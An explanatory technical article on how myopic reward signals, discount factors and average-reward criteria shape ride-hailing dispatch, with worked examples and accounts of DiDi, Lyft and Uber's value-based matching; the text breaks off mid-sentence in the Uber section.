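# Myopic reward signals in deployed optimisers: when immediate revenue diverges from long-run objectives

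## What is a myopic reward signal?

A myopic reward signal is a score that counts the immediate result of an action and leaves out later consequences that matter to the goal. It causes trouble when software repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and its owner grades each choice on what it brings in immediately, such as a fare, a click or a sale. The software can pick the top-scoring option every time and still earn the owner less over the month. Ride-hailing is the standard example because the delayed cost is easy to locate at the place where each trip ends.

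Suppose a driver is free in the centre of a city and two passengers ask for rides. One is going to a distant suburb and will pay a high fare, while the other is going a short way across the centre and will pay less. The dispatcher, the software that matches requests to drivers, can assign the driver only one of these trips. If it compares fares, it picks the suburban trip. The driver then drops the passenger where hardly anyone needs a ride, and waits there or drives back empty. The shorter trip would have left the driver in the centre, close to the next customers.

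How good an area is for a driver looking for the next ride depends on the number of requests relative to the number of other drivers nearby. The best policy in *Optimal Passenger-Seeking Policies on E-hailing Platforms* (2019) favours areas with few drivers per request, where the chance of a match is high. These are not necessarily the areas with the most demand. For example, a quiet suburb with no other cars can be a better place to finish a trip than a busy square with a queue of empty ones.

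Favouring immediate revenue can also harm the rest of the fleet and riders. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order-dispatching via Order-Vehicle Distribution Matching* (2019) describes the effect on a whole fleet. Giving vehicles the high-price orders looks good in a single round of matching, but if those trips soon leave cars and requests in different places, fewer requests get a car and drivers earn less over the longer run. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes the same risk for riders. A greedy match, which takes the best option of the moment, can balance drivers and riders now but lead to longer waits or higher prices elsewhere in the city later.

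### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, describes this choice in terms of states, actions and policies. The *state* is the situation at the moment of choice. For the dispatcher at the Chinese company DiDi, a driver's state is a place and a time of day (Qin, Tang and colleagues, *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*). The dispatcher at the American company Lyft adds the local supply of cars and demand for rides (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023, *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*). The *action* is what the dispatcher has the driver do next, either serve a particular request or stay idle. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "take the highest fare on offer" or "take the nearest passenger".

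The *reward* is the number the optimiser receives for one action. At DiDi it is the price of the trip, at Lyft the driver's earnings from the trip, and at both companies it is zero for idling. The *return* is the total of the rewards over a stretch of time, and the *horizon* is how far ahead that stretch reaches. Later rewards often get less weight. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward for each unit of time it is late. With $R_{t+1}$ as the reward for the action at time $t$, the discounted return is

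$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

Set γ to 0 and every term but one disappears:

$$G_t = R_{t+1}.$$

An optimiser that maximises this quantity is strictly myopic because it compares only fares. That does no harm if its actions don't affect the states that follow. For example, if every trip took equally long and ended in an equally good place, always choosing the highest fare would earn the highest possible total. Myopia becomes a problem when current choices affect later options, as nearly all do in ride-hailing, because every trip moves a car.

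The return also splits into two parts, the immediate reward and everything after it: $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The *continuation value* is the expected size of the second part, that is, the return to expect from the situation an action leads to. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, uses the field's standard notation: $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after first taking action $a$ there. For a trip that pays $r$, lasts $d$ units of time and ends in state $s'$, and leaving aside cancellations and the exact moment of payment,

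$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma^{d} V(s').$$

Call the suburban trip A and the central trip B. Trip A pays more, so $r_A > r_B$. It is nevertheless the wrong choice whenever

$$r_A - r_B < \gamma^{d_B} V(s'_B) - \gamma^{d_A} V(s'_A),$$

which is to say, whenever the extra fare is smaller than the continuation value the driver gives up to get it. Because the state includes the time of day, the inequality covers the length of the trip as well as its destination. A long ride delivers the driver later, with less of the working day left.

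Azagirre and colleagues explain $V$ as the money an average driver at a given place and time will earn in the following hours. They treat a trip's true value to the driver as its fare plus the effect of the move on later rides. The dispatcher has the fare before it makes the match, but the continuation value has to be estimated because it depends on requests that nobody has made yet and on how the dispatcher will handle them. People building such systems understandably start with the fare.

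Used alone, the fare is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the goal. Proxies are normal in this field. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the designer's real preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the optimiser always works on an approximation. A proxy can be useful without matching the goal in size. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the options. The single fare is misspecified in the driver's case because A has the higher fare but B leads to a higher income for the day.

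### Where short-sightedness enters

A deployed system can become short-sighted because of its reward, the horizon used in training, or the period over which its owner tests it. These are separate decisions, often made by different teams, and getting one right does not correct the others.

*RideGym* (2026), a standard interface for ride-sharing systems, includes a reward that rises with trip distance and the number of passengers, and falls with travel time and with the detours that a new passenger imposes on those already on board. It does not include demand at the destination. This omission matters if the optimiser maximises each reward separately, because a trip to an area with no demand then scores the same as an otherwise identical trip to a busy one. If the optimiser maximises the total reward over a shift, a destination with no demand lowers that total, because the car receives zero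 reward while it stands empty.

Some consequences never appear in the reward, however many future rewards are summed. Qin and colleagues explain why DiDi's older dispatcher did not score matches by price, although drivers' income was one of its objectives. When requests outnumbered drivers, scoring by price would have served the most expensive trips first and repeatedly passed over the short ones. If a passenger gave up after a third failed request, the reward would not include that loss. The older dispatcher instead minimised the distance to the pickup, which protected passengers from long waits. The DiDi team still describes this as myopic because it ignored where the trip would leave the car.

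The training horizon is the period over which the optimiser counts rewards while it learns. One way to shorten it is to ignore all rewards after a fixed time. DiDi's estimate of the value of a place and time counts rewards only until the end of the day, so training does not penalise a match that leaves cars in the wrong districts the next morning. A day is long enough to account for what a driver will do after the next drop-off, but far too short to account for whether the driver will still be working for the company in spring.

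Discounting shortens the horizon more gradually. A discount can represent something real, such as interest or the chance that a driver logs off before later fares arrive, but often it is there for mathematical convenience. Uber's model has no final day, and its engineers describe the discount factor as "a numerical trick" that keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) regard this practice as a problem in settings that have no inherent notion of discounting, and they examine maximising the average reward per unit of time instead, which needs no discount factor. Their objection matters here because a factor chosen to make the sum converge also affects how much later consequences count. The weights in the formula add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many units of time the optimiser effectively looks ahead. The length of that unit matters too, since a γ very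 close to 1 can still give rewards an hour away almost no weight if it applies every second.

The evaluation window is the period over which the owner measures results before deciding which algorithm to keep. Ride-hailing companies cannot give half their users a new dispatcher and compare, because both halves draw on the same cars. They use a switchback test, which alternates two algorithms over time slices in the same city. DiDi's slices lasted three hours, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of an algorithm with a long horizon may arrive during the other algorithm's slice. Harm can carry over in the same way. When an algorithm ranks by fare, the high fare counts in its own slice, but the empty drive back from a suburb can fall in the other algorithm's slice and make that algorithm look worse than it is.

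Each time Lyft switched to the forward-looking algorithm, most of its measures took two to three hours to settle, because a dispatcher can only move drivers through the trips that passengers request. Azagirre and colleagues concluded that they needed slices of more than four hours to measure the settled state, which was unusually long for Lyft. Longer slices mean fewer per week, which makes the test longer and more expensive. DiDi's concern about day-long slices was that days differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. These problems encourage companies to use short windows, which favour the algorithm whose benefits come first. An owner could therefore train a dispatcher on whole-day returns, compare its takings over one hour with those of a dispatcher that ranks trips by fare, and discard the better one.

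*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), a paper on a later DiDi dispatcher, describes the methods then in use on ride-hailing platforms as mostly myopic or, where they did look ahead, based on fixed rules. Some methods are more myopic than others. Sending the nearest free driver to each request as it arrives is about as myopic as dispatching can be. Collecting requests for a few seconds and matching them together gives better pairings, but it still covers only requests that are already open and doesn't account for what happens in the next hour.

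### A short horizon and a wrong quantity

If the goal is to maximise a driver's income, fares are the right thing to count, because income consists of fares. Maximising the fare one trip at a time can still be a mistake, but only because it leaves out the fares from later trips. Counting something other than income, such as the number of trips, is a different mistake and needs a different fix.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three kinds of misspecified proxy. A proxy has a scope misspecification when it measures what the designer cares about over too small a domain of time or space. Their example is a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Ranking trips by fare when the goal is the day's income is also a scope misspecification, because it measures income over too short a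 time. A proxy has an ontological misspecification when it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed instead of average commute length. A misweighted proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions.

A useful check is to measure the same quantity over a longer period and see whether the options are then ranked correctly. If the reward is fares and the goal is a driver's income, they are, because the central trip leads to higher total fares over the day. If the reward is the number of trips, they may not be, because a driver can complete many short, badly paid rides in a day, and counting trips for a month would still not measure income.

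The distinction is less sharp than the check suggests because it depends on the horizon. Qin, Zhu and Ye (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Ridesharing*, point out that persistently bad service eventually shows up in the financial figures as users leave for competitors. Over several years, then, financial measures alone would in principle reflect passenger satisfaction. In practice, the feedback takes so long that an optimiser has little chance of learning from it, so designers add a separate term to the reward. The travel-time and detour terms in *RideGym*, for example, represent passenger satisfaction, which may affect whether people keep using the platform. A designer can therefore compensate for a horizon that is too short by changing what the reward measures, but this introduces another proxy.

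Engineers will not find the error by improving the optimiser either. Rawat notes that engineers in this tradition typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute and deploy the best policy for it. A more powerful method will then maximise the single fare more reliably.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) attributes this to selection pressure, meaning that optimisation pushes a system towards cases where the measure is high, whether or not they serve the goal well.

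### Two meanings of sustained activity

A platform that wants to plan beyond the next fare may aim to keep drivers active. That goal can mean two things, which require different data and different time horizons.

On one reading, sustained activity is the share of a driver's working time that goes to paid trips, which the industry calls utilisation. The suburban trip lowers utilisation within the hour, and the drop appears in the dispatcher's records as idle time. Qin and colleagues tie DiDi's income objective closely to utilisation. They assume that the number of drivers and the hours each one works are fixed in advance, so maximising the time in service is the same as minimising the time drivers spend waiting and driving to pickups.

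On the other reading, sustained activity means that the driver is still working for the platform months later. This is retention, the share of drivers who remain active after a given time. DiDi's model assumes a fixed set of drivers, so it cannot represent one who quits. Lyft's estimate averages what drivers at a given place and time went on to earn, including those who logged off early. Ending a shift early therefore lowers the estimate, but a driver's permanent departure months later does not. In their survey, Qin and colleagues treat drivers' decisions about whether to take part and how long to work as a separate response that depends on pay, and they report that reinforcement-learning work on pricing had not yet widely taken it into account.

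A dispatcher can raise utilisation without improving retention. It could keep drivers busy all day on trips that pay too little for the effort and lose them within months, while drivers with long gaps between well-paid trips might stay for years. When a company reports that a forward-looking dispatcher reduced idle time, it has measured utilisation, so we can't tell from that result whether more drivers stayed.

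## How can the best-paid trip lower a driver's earnings?

The best-paid trip lowers a driver's earnings when the driver could have earned more elsewhere in the time it takes up, including time after the drop-off. In an invented example, a city has a busy centre and a quiet suburb. In the centre, a driver waits 5 minutes and can then choose between two trips. The central trip pays $12, takes 20 minutes and ends in the centre. The suburban trip pays $30, takes 40 minutes and ends in the suburb, where the driver waits 50 minutes for a $15, 25-minute trip back to the centre.

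The suburban trip pays better on any measure that ignores the time after drop-off. Its fare is two and a half times as high. It pays $0.75 per minute of driving, compared with $0.60 for the central trip, or $0.67 compared with $0.48 if we include the 5-minute wait beforehand. *Rethinking Order Dispatching in Online Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that early industry methods matched drivers to orders on price alone, which could send drivers to the suburbs for a short-term gain.

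To compare the two trips properly, we have to follow the driver until they are back in the centre and free again.

| | Always the central trip | Always the suburban trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fares per cycle | $12 | $30 + $15 = $45 |
| Minutes per cycle | 5 + 20 = 25 | 5 + 40 + 50 + 25 = 120 |
| Earnings per hour | $28.80 | $22.50 |
| Share of time on paid trips | 20 of 25 minutes (80%) | 65 of 120 minutes (54%) |

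The driver who always takes the higher fare earns $6.30 an hour less. The waiting times here are fixed, but random waits averaging 5 and 50 minutes would give the same hourly earnings. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, studied decisions that take unequal and random amounts of time, and found that only the mean of each duration affects the long-run average.

The suburban trip would be the better choice if the suburban wait fell below about 24 minutes, or if the central wait rose above about 14.5 minutes, for example because too many drivers stayed in the centre. Shi, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Assign*, simulated four drivers under an algorithm that maximised only the drivers' total earnings. One driver's trip ended in a remote area, and that driver had low hourly earnings because it was difficult to get back. Another driver happened to end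 a trip in a busy area and earned more. But a third driver, who stayed in the busy area, rarely received a request and also earned little.

The driver could also return empty instead of waiting 50 minutes in the suburb. If the drive back takes 25 minutes, the suburban trip brings in $30 every 70 minutes, or $25.71 an hour before fuel. That is more than the driver would make by waiting for the return fare, but less than the central trip brings in. The calculations below assume the driver waits, as in the original example.

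### The cost of arriving in the suburb

Without discounting, the continuation value of every place is infinite if the driver works forever, so we need to compare places differently. Howard's solution is to charge for time. Let $g$ be the average earnings per minute, which he calls the gain, and let $h(s)$ be the relative value of arriving in place $s$. If a driver arriving there next collects $r$, after $t$ minutes of waiting and driving, and ends up in $s'$, then

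$$h(s) = r - g\,t + h(s').$$

A driver who always takes the central trip earns $0.48 a minute, so each minute costs $0.48. We can set the value of arriving in the centre to zero because only differences matter. A driver who arrives in the suburb then spends 75 minutes waiting and driving back, and collects $15:

$$h(\text{suburb}) = 15 - 0.48 \times 75 + 0 = -21.$$

The driver would have earned $36 in those 75 minutes in the centre, so arriving in the suburb is worth $21 less than arriving there.

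Now we can value both trips from the moment of choice:

$$\text{central: } 12 - 0.48 \times 20 + 0 = 2.40$$

$$\text{suburban: } 30 - 0.48 \times 40 - 21 = -10.20$$

The suburban trip leaves the driver $12.60 worse off, so it would have to pay $42.60 to break even. The full cycle takes 120 minutes, which should bring in $57.60 at $0.48 a minute. The return trip pays $15, leaving $42.60 for the outward trip. If the driver went back empty instead of waiting, the break-even fare would fall to $33.60.

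This calculation is somewhat circular because it uses $0.48, which is what the best policy earns, and nobody knows the best policy in advance. Howard gets around this by starting with any policy, working out its gain and relative values, and then looking for a choice that does better at those values. Suppose a driver always goes to the suburb and earns $0.375 a minute. At that rate the central trip is worth $4.50 and the suburban trip about $1.88, so the driver should switch. Recalculating with the central trip gives the figures above, and no further change helps. A real platform has far more places and has to estimate their values from trip data.

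Howard used a taxi driver to illustrate this kind of problem in a 1960 textbook. The driver works in three towns, A, B and C, and after each drop-off can cruise for a passenger, go to a taxi stand or, except in B, wait for a radio call. In Bricker's version (*MDP*, 2001), cruising has the highest expected payoff for the next trip in every town, at $8 in A, $16 in B and $7 in C, compared with $2.75, $15 and $4 at the taxi stand. Yet always going to the stand earns the most per trip on average, $13.34, while Bricker's tables imply an average of $9.20 for always cruising. The stand does better because its passengers usually want to go to B, where trips pay most. A driver who always uses the stand starts 86% of trips in B, compared with 20% for one who always cruises.

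Those averages ignore the length of each trip. When Bricker maximises earnings per minute instead, the best policy changes in town A, where the driver should now cruise. The unit of the average can therefore change the decision, though the gain here is tiny, from about $0.358 to $0.359 a minute.

Choosing the option with the highest earnings per minute can still lower long-run earnings. Howard's 1964 paper includes a machine that earns 6 per unit of time under normal maintenance and 4 under expensive maintenance. When it breaks down, an inside repair crew costs 3 per unit of time and an outside crew costs 5, once Howard spreads the restarting charge over the repair. Normal maintenance and the inside crew have the better immediate rates, but together they give a long-run average of 1. Expensive maintenance and the outside crew give an average of 2, because the maintenance makes the machine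 run longer between breakdowns and the crew repairs it faster.

### When discounting reverses the choice

An optimiser can count every future fare and still choose the suburban trip if it discounts later fares heavily enough. It is easiest to describe a discount by its half-life, the delay after which a reward counts half as much. With a half-life of $H$ minutes, the discount factor per minute is

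$$\gamma = 2^{-1/H}.$$

Suppose the platform credits each fare in full when it assigns the trip. After a central trip, the next choice comes 25 minutes later, following 20 minutes of driving and 5 of waiting. After a suburban trip, the return fare comes 90 minutes later and the next choice in the centre after 120 minutes. The discounted values of always making the same choice are therefore

$$V_{\text{central}} = \frac{12}{1-\gamma^{25}}, \qquad V_{\text{suburban}} = \frac{30 + 15\gamma^{90}}{1-\gamma^{120}}.$$

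These are equal when γ is about 0.988 a minute, a half-life of about 56 minutes. At 56 minutes the suburban trip is worth $45.15 and the central trip $45.09. At 57 minutes the central trip is worth more, at $45.78 to the suburban trip's $45.62. If the half-life is shorter than about 56 minutes, the optimiser sends the driver to the suburb.

An engineer could easily miss this when choosing a discount factor, because values that select different trips can both seem far-sighted. A factor of 0.98 a minute has a half-life of 34 minutes and selects the suburban trip, while 0.99 has a half-life of 69 minutes and selects the central one.

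The result also depends on when the platform credits the fare. If it does so at drop-off, the central fare arrives after 20 minutes, the suburban fare after 40 and the return fare after 115:

$$V_{\text{central}} = \frac{12\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{25}}, \qquad V_{\text{suburban}} = \frac{30\gamma^{40} + 15\gamma^{115}}{1-\gamma^{120}}.$$

The central trip now has the higher discounted value for every discount factor between 0 and 1. With a half-life of 56 minutes, it is worth $35.20, against $28.31 for the suburban trip. The discount now reduces the suburban fare for arriving later, whereas before it counted that fare in full and reduced only what came afterwards. A third option is to spread the fare evenly over the ride, as Shi and colleagues do when they define a driver's earnings in each short batch of matching. The choice then reverses at a half-life of about 33 minutes.

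Real dispatching systems can contain more than one of these conventions. When Yang and colleagues match drivers to orders, they add an order's full price to a value for its destination, and discount only the destination value according to the length of the trip. But in their model's reward, they count each fare at the time and place where the trip ends. How short-sighted such a system is depends on the timing of the payments as well as the discount factor.

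### How much can one greedy choice lose?

There is a general limit to the damage from a single greedy choice, provided that the driver chooses well afterwards. Suppose option $a$ pays $r_a$, takes $t_a$ minutes and ends in place $s_a$. Put everything except the fare into one term,

$$c_a = h(s_a) - g\,t_a,$$

which is the continuation value with the cost of time included. The full value of the option is then $r_a + c_a$. With discounting, $c_a$ becomes $\gamma^{t_a}V(s_a)$ and the proof below does not change.

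Let $m$ be the option with the highest fare, which the greedy optimiser takes, and let $b$ be the option with the highest full value. The loss is

$$L = (r_b + c_b) - (r_m + c_m) = (c_b - c_m) - (r_m - r_b).$$

The last bracket cannot be negative, because no option pays more than $m$. Therefore

$$L \le c_b - c_m \le \max_a c_a - \min_a c_a.$$

A driver who takes the best-paid trip loses at most the spread in continuation values. In the two-zone example, the central trip's continuation value is −$9.60, the cost of 20 minutes. The suburban trip's is −$40.20, from $19.20 for the driving time and $21 for the destination. The spread is $30.60, but the driver loses only $12.60 because the suburban trip pays $18 more.

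The bound would fail if we left out the cost of time. Arriving in the suburb is only $21 worse than arriving in the centre, but if the suburban trip paid $12.01, a greedy optimiser would choose it and lose $30.59. If a dispatcher subtracted the cost of driving time from each fare before ranking the trips, $21 would be a valid bound. The dispatcher would still make the wrong choice at the original fares, because the suburban trip would score $10.80 and the central trip $2.40.

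The driver who always makes the greedy choice and goes to the suburb loses $12.60 every 120 minutes, or $6.30 an hour, which is exactly the difference between the two columns in the table. Howard proves that the difference in gain between two policies is the sum of their per-minute differences in each situation, weighted by the share of time spent there. A small loss per choice in a situation that comes up all day can therefore reduce earnings more than a large loss in a rare one.

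The bound also guarantees that myopia is harmless when the spread is zero or when the best fare exceeds the second-best by more than the spread. Greedy choices are right, too, when the best-paid trip has the best continuation value, as a well-paid trip from the suburb into the centre might.

The end of a shift can have the same effect. Suppose the driver will log off in 45 minutes and doesn't mind where. The suburban trip brings in $30, while two central trips with a 5-minute wait between them bring in $24. With 65 minutes left, the driver earns the most, $42, by taking one central trip first and the suburban trip last. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Value Functions* that the best policy for a fixed period typically changes as the end approaches. Here, it becomes greedy on the final trip.

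### Choosing without a discount factor

A small change in the discount factor can thus reverse the decision. Average reward, the alternative that Dewanto and Gallagher examine, avoids that risk. It is the total divided by the time as the period grows without limit:

$$g_\pi = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{earnings up to time } T]}{T}.$$

This is Howard's gain, which in the example is $0.48 a minute for the central trip and $0.375 a minute for the suburban trip. The gain is the same whether the platform credits fares at assignment or at drop-off, because a fixed delay has no effect on a long-run average.

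Average reward has a flaw too, because it leaves out anything that happens only once. Suppose the driver starts at an airport and never returns there. The first trip can be to the centre or the suburb, and either pays $20 for 20 minutes. If the driver takes only central trips after that, the long-run average is $0.48 a minute either way, even though choosing the suburb first costs the driver $21.

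Van Roy breaks such ties with a second quantity, the *bias*, which is the total by which a policy's rewards run ahead of or behind its own average from a given starting point. He ranks policies by gain first and uses bias only when the gains are equal. Discounting with a factor close to 1 leads to almost the same ranking. For a policy with gain $\lambda$ and bias $V$, both measured per step, the discounted value is

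$$V_\gamma(s) = \frac{\lambda(s)}{1-\gamma} + V(s) + O(1-\gamma),$$

where the last term shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit, so even a small difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias. When two policies have the same gain, the bias decides.

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, considered a system with finitely many states and actions, and treated the case without discounting as the limit of cases with discounting. The criterion now named after him requires a policy to be best for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a policy can have the best possible average without meeting this stricter requirement. The airport driver who goes to the suburb follows such a policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy sends the driver to the centre, because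 the $21 still counts with any discount factor close to 1. In the two-zone problem, always taking the central trip is Blackwell optimal.

How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the problem. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor. Any policy that is optimal for a discount factor above the threshold is also Blackwell optimal. In the two-zone example with fares credited at assignment, the threshold is the 0.988 a minute calculated above. An engineer who knows the threshold can use an ordinary discounted method with any factor above it, and the exact choice won't change the answer.

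*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends choosing a discount factor at or above the threshold but not too close to 1, because computers work with limited precision. With a factor extremely close to 1, the computation may identify policies with the best gain or bias without separating the Blackwell-optimal ones among them. The discount factor therefore still has to be chosen for the computation, even though it is no longer part of the goal.

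Both criteria also assume that the work goes on forever under stable conditions. Bricker remarks that this assumption is problematic for the taxi driver, whose day ends. Neither criterion corrects a reward that measures the wrong thing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that can collect a large reward only by passing through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. It must then spend a long time in a state with zero reward. Going for the large reward gives the best average. But if the designer mistakenly credits the intermediate state with a twentieth of the large reward, an agent that maximises average reward stays there forever, provided that the large reward is big enough and the time in the zero-reward state is long enough. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible in that environment.

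## How do ride-hailing platforms account for where a trip ends?

DiDi, Lyft and Uber estimate what a driver can expect to earn from each place and time, and add the change in that estimate to the fare when they score a match between a driver and a rider. This lowers the score of a trip to an area with few customers and raises the score of a low-fare trip towards waiting customers.

DiDi has published the fullest account. At first it broadcast each request to every available driver within a set radius and gave it to the first to accept. It later moved to central matching, in which the dispatcher collects open requests and free drivers for a few seconds and pairs them all at once.

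### Matching a batch

Waiting a few seconds before assigning a driver helps because the nearest driver for one rider may be the only close driver for the next. In an example from Lyft given by Azagirre and colleagues, driver B is 2 minutes from the first rider and driver A is 3 minutes away. A second rider appears a minute later, 5 minutes from B and 10 from A. If the dispatcher has already sent B to the first rider, A has to pick up the second, and the two pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes of driving. If it held the first request, it can send A to the first rider and B to the second, for 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

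Always sending the nearest driver can also make a shortage worse. When few drivers are free, the nearest one is far away, and the long pickup keeps that driver busy for longer. This leaves even fewer drivers free for the next request.

Holding requests for longer gives better matches between riders and drivers but makes riders wait. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RAST-MoE-RL*, trained a program to decide in each zone whether to match now or hold. In a simulation built on Uber trips in San Francisco, it cut the average delay before a match by 10% and the delay before pickup by 15%. Such a program can learn to reject distant passengers or hold requests indefinitely if its reward penalises pickup delay too heavily, and it goes back to matching immediately if the penalty on holding is too heavy.

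Once DiDi's dispatcher has a batch, it discards the pairs that are too far apart and gives each remaining pair of request $o$ and driver $x$ a weight $w_{ox}$. It then solves an assignment problem:

$$\max_z \sum_{o,x} w_{ox} z_{ox} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x z_{ox} \le 1, \quad \sum_o z_{ox} \le 1, \quad z_{ox} \in \{0,1\}.$$

$z_{ox} = 1$ means that driver $x$ gets request $o$. The two sums limit each request to one driver and each driver to one request. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight. When DiDi began to account for where trips end, it kept this step and changed only the weights.

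### Why DiDi did not use price as the weight

Weighting trips by price would make pickups longer and, as described earlier, would repeatedly pass over short trips. Price looks like the obvious weight for maximising drivers' income because a DiDi driver receives a fixed percentage of it.

A trip has the same price whichever driver serves it, so weighting matches by price does not separate a nearby driver from a distant one. Suppose two drivers are free and two passengers have requested trips for $30 and $12. Both ways of pairing them have a total weight of $42, even if the pickups take 2 and 3 minutes in one pairing and 12 and 14 in the other. Long pickups use up drivers' time and make passengers more likely to cancel, and a cancelled trip earns no fare.

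Qin and colleagues therefore made the weight in the older dispatcher the negative of the pickup distance, which takes no account of the destination.

### Estimating the value of a place and time

DiDi divides the city into hexagonal cells and the day into periods of a few minutes. Each combination of cell and period is a state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the amount an average driver in that state can expect to earn over the rest of the day, with later fares discounted.

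One way to estimate $V(s)$ is to average what drivers went on to earn after passing through $s$. But each driver's total depends on a whole day of luck, and many states have few visits. *Temporal-difference learning* updates the estimate after every trip instead, using the current estimate for the destination in place of the rest of the day:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\hat r + \gamma^{\tau_e+\tau_o} V(s') - V(s)\right].$$

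The driver accepts the trip in state $s$, takes time $\tau_e$ to reach the passenger and $\tau_o$ to complete the ride, and ends in state $s'$. The term $\hat r$ is the discounted fare, which DiDi spreads evenly over the ride. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much one trip changes the estimate. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the value this trip implies for $s$ and the current estimate.

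In an invented example without discounting, the estimated value of a place at 3 pm is $100. A driver leaves it on a $20 trip and arrives at 3:30 in a place worth $90, which implies that the starting place was worth $110. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to $101. Another driver waits in the same starting place from 3 pm to 3:30, when it is worth $86. Waiting earns nothing, so this observation lowers the 3 pm estimate from $101 to $99.50.

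All values start at zero, so the first updates reflect only immediate fares. As the method processes about a month of recorded trips and idle time, low earnings in a suburb first reduce that suburb's value, then the value of places from which drivers often travel there.

A suburb's value as a destination also changes during the day, so a fixed rule against suburban trips would be wrong in the morning. In one major Chinese city, DiDi's estimates are higher in the suburbs before the morning rush, because many passengers there are about to travel to the centre, where demand will then be high. Before the evening rush, the estimates are higher in the centre.

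A table of values is unreliable for cells with few trips. DiDi later replaced it with a neural network that represents each location at several scales, so its estimate for a cell with few trips can use data from the surrounding area. The network can also account for current supply and demand, and engineers can reuse parts of it in another city.

### Fare plus change in value

With these estimates, DiDi's weight for a match becomes

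$$w_{ox} = \hat p + \gamma^{\hat\tau_e+\hat\tau_o} V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted fare, discounted in the same way as $\hat r$, and the times are predictions too. This is the temporal-difference error again, calculated before the trip. It estimates how much better off the driver would be with this trip than the average for their current place and time.

The weight includes price again, but a long trip no longer has an automatic advantage, because it ends later in the day and leaves less time to earn. Suppose a driver can expect to earn about $30 an hour anywhere in the city. A 40-minute trip for $22 takes time worth $20, for a gain of $2. A 10-minute trip for $9 takes time worth $5, for a gain of $4, so it gets the higher weight. A long pickup also lowers the weight because it takes up earning time.

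When requests outnumber drivers, the passengers most likely to be passed over are now those whose trips end where drivers earn little. DiDi had worried about repeatedly ignoring short trips, but the new weight has no term for the harm of repeatedly ignoring these passengers.

Subtracting $V(s)$ matters when there are more drivers than requests. Suppose two drivers are equally close to a passenger whose trip pays $15 and ends in a place worth $90. One driver is on a busy street worth $100 and the other is on a quiet street worth $80. Both matches score $105 before the subtraction, but afterwards the match with the driver on the busy street scores $5 and the other scores $25, so the driver on the quiet street gets the trip. The two drivers can then expect $105 + $100 = $205 between them, compared with $185 if the driver on the busy street had taken it. Qin and colleagues add that this is fairer,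 since it gives work to the driver with the poorer prospects.

The values describe earnings under the current dispatcher, so they become outdated when new weights start sending cars elsewhere. DiDi therefore collects new data, re-estimates the values and updates the weights, in a cycle that can take days or weeks. The method also values each driver separately, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of these values only approximates the value of the whole fleet. If one batch sends ten cars to the same busy district, the method can credit each match with the full benefit of arriving there, although the ten drivers will compete for the same passengers.

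The later DiDi dispatcher in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* updates its values continuously from live requests. Because a driver may refuse an assignment or a passenger may cancel, each update averages over completion and failure according to their predicted probabilities. The system also smooths prices, so that a temporary promotion does not make a place look permanently valuable. Its weight is

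$$w_{ox} = p_c\left[w_{\text{rew}}\, r^* + w_{\text{res}}\,(\gamma V(s') - V(s))^* - w_p f^*\right],$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of completion, $f$ is a penalty such as pickup distance, and the asterisks mark quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. DiDi sets $w_{\text{res}} = 1 - w_{\text{rew}}$, so a single number controls how much the dispatcher looks ahead. At $w_{\text{rew}} = 1$ it ignores the destination.

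DiDi lets these weights change over the day and tunes them in a simulator for a chosen target, such as total driver income. This makes it easier to add business rules. But a rescaled weight no longer equals the money a driver can expect to gain, so the balance between present and future depends on how well the simulator represents the city.

### Idle time at Lyft and Uber

Lyft's dispatcher also learns as it runs. It updates its estimates of driver value every matching cycle, treating each idle driver as having made a four-second trip that paid nothing. In Miami, this let the estimates follow a change that a table learned from last month's trips could not have followed. They rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand went up and drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels by the end of that week.

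Uber trains a neural network on past trips and retrains it weekly. The company's post on the system gives no year, but the index of Uber's engineering blog has an entry for 2 July 2025. For a completed trip, the network learns to predict

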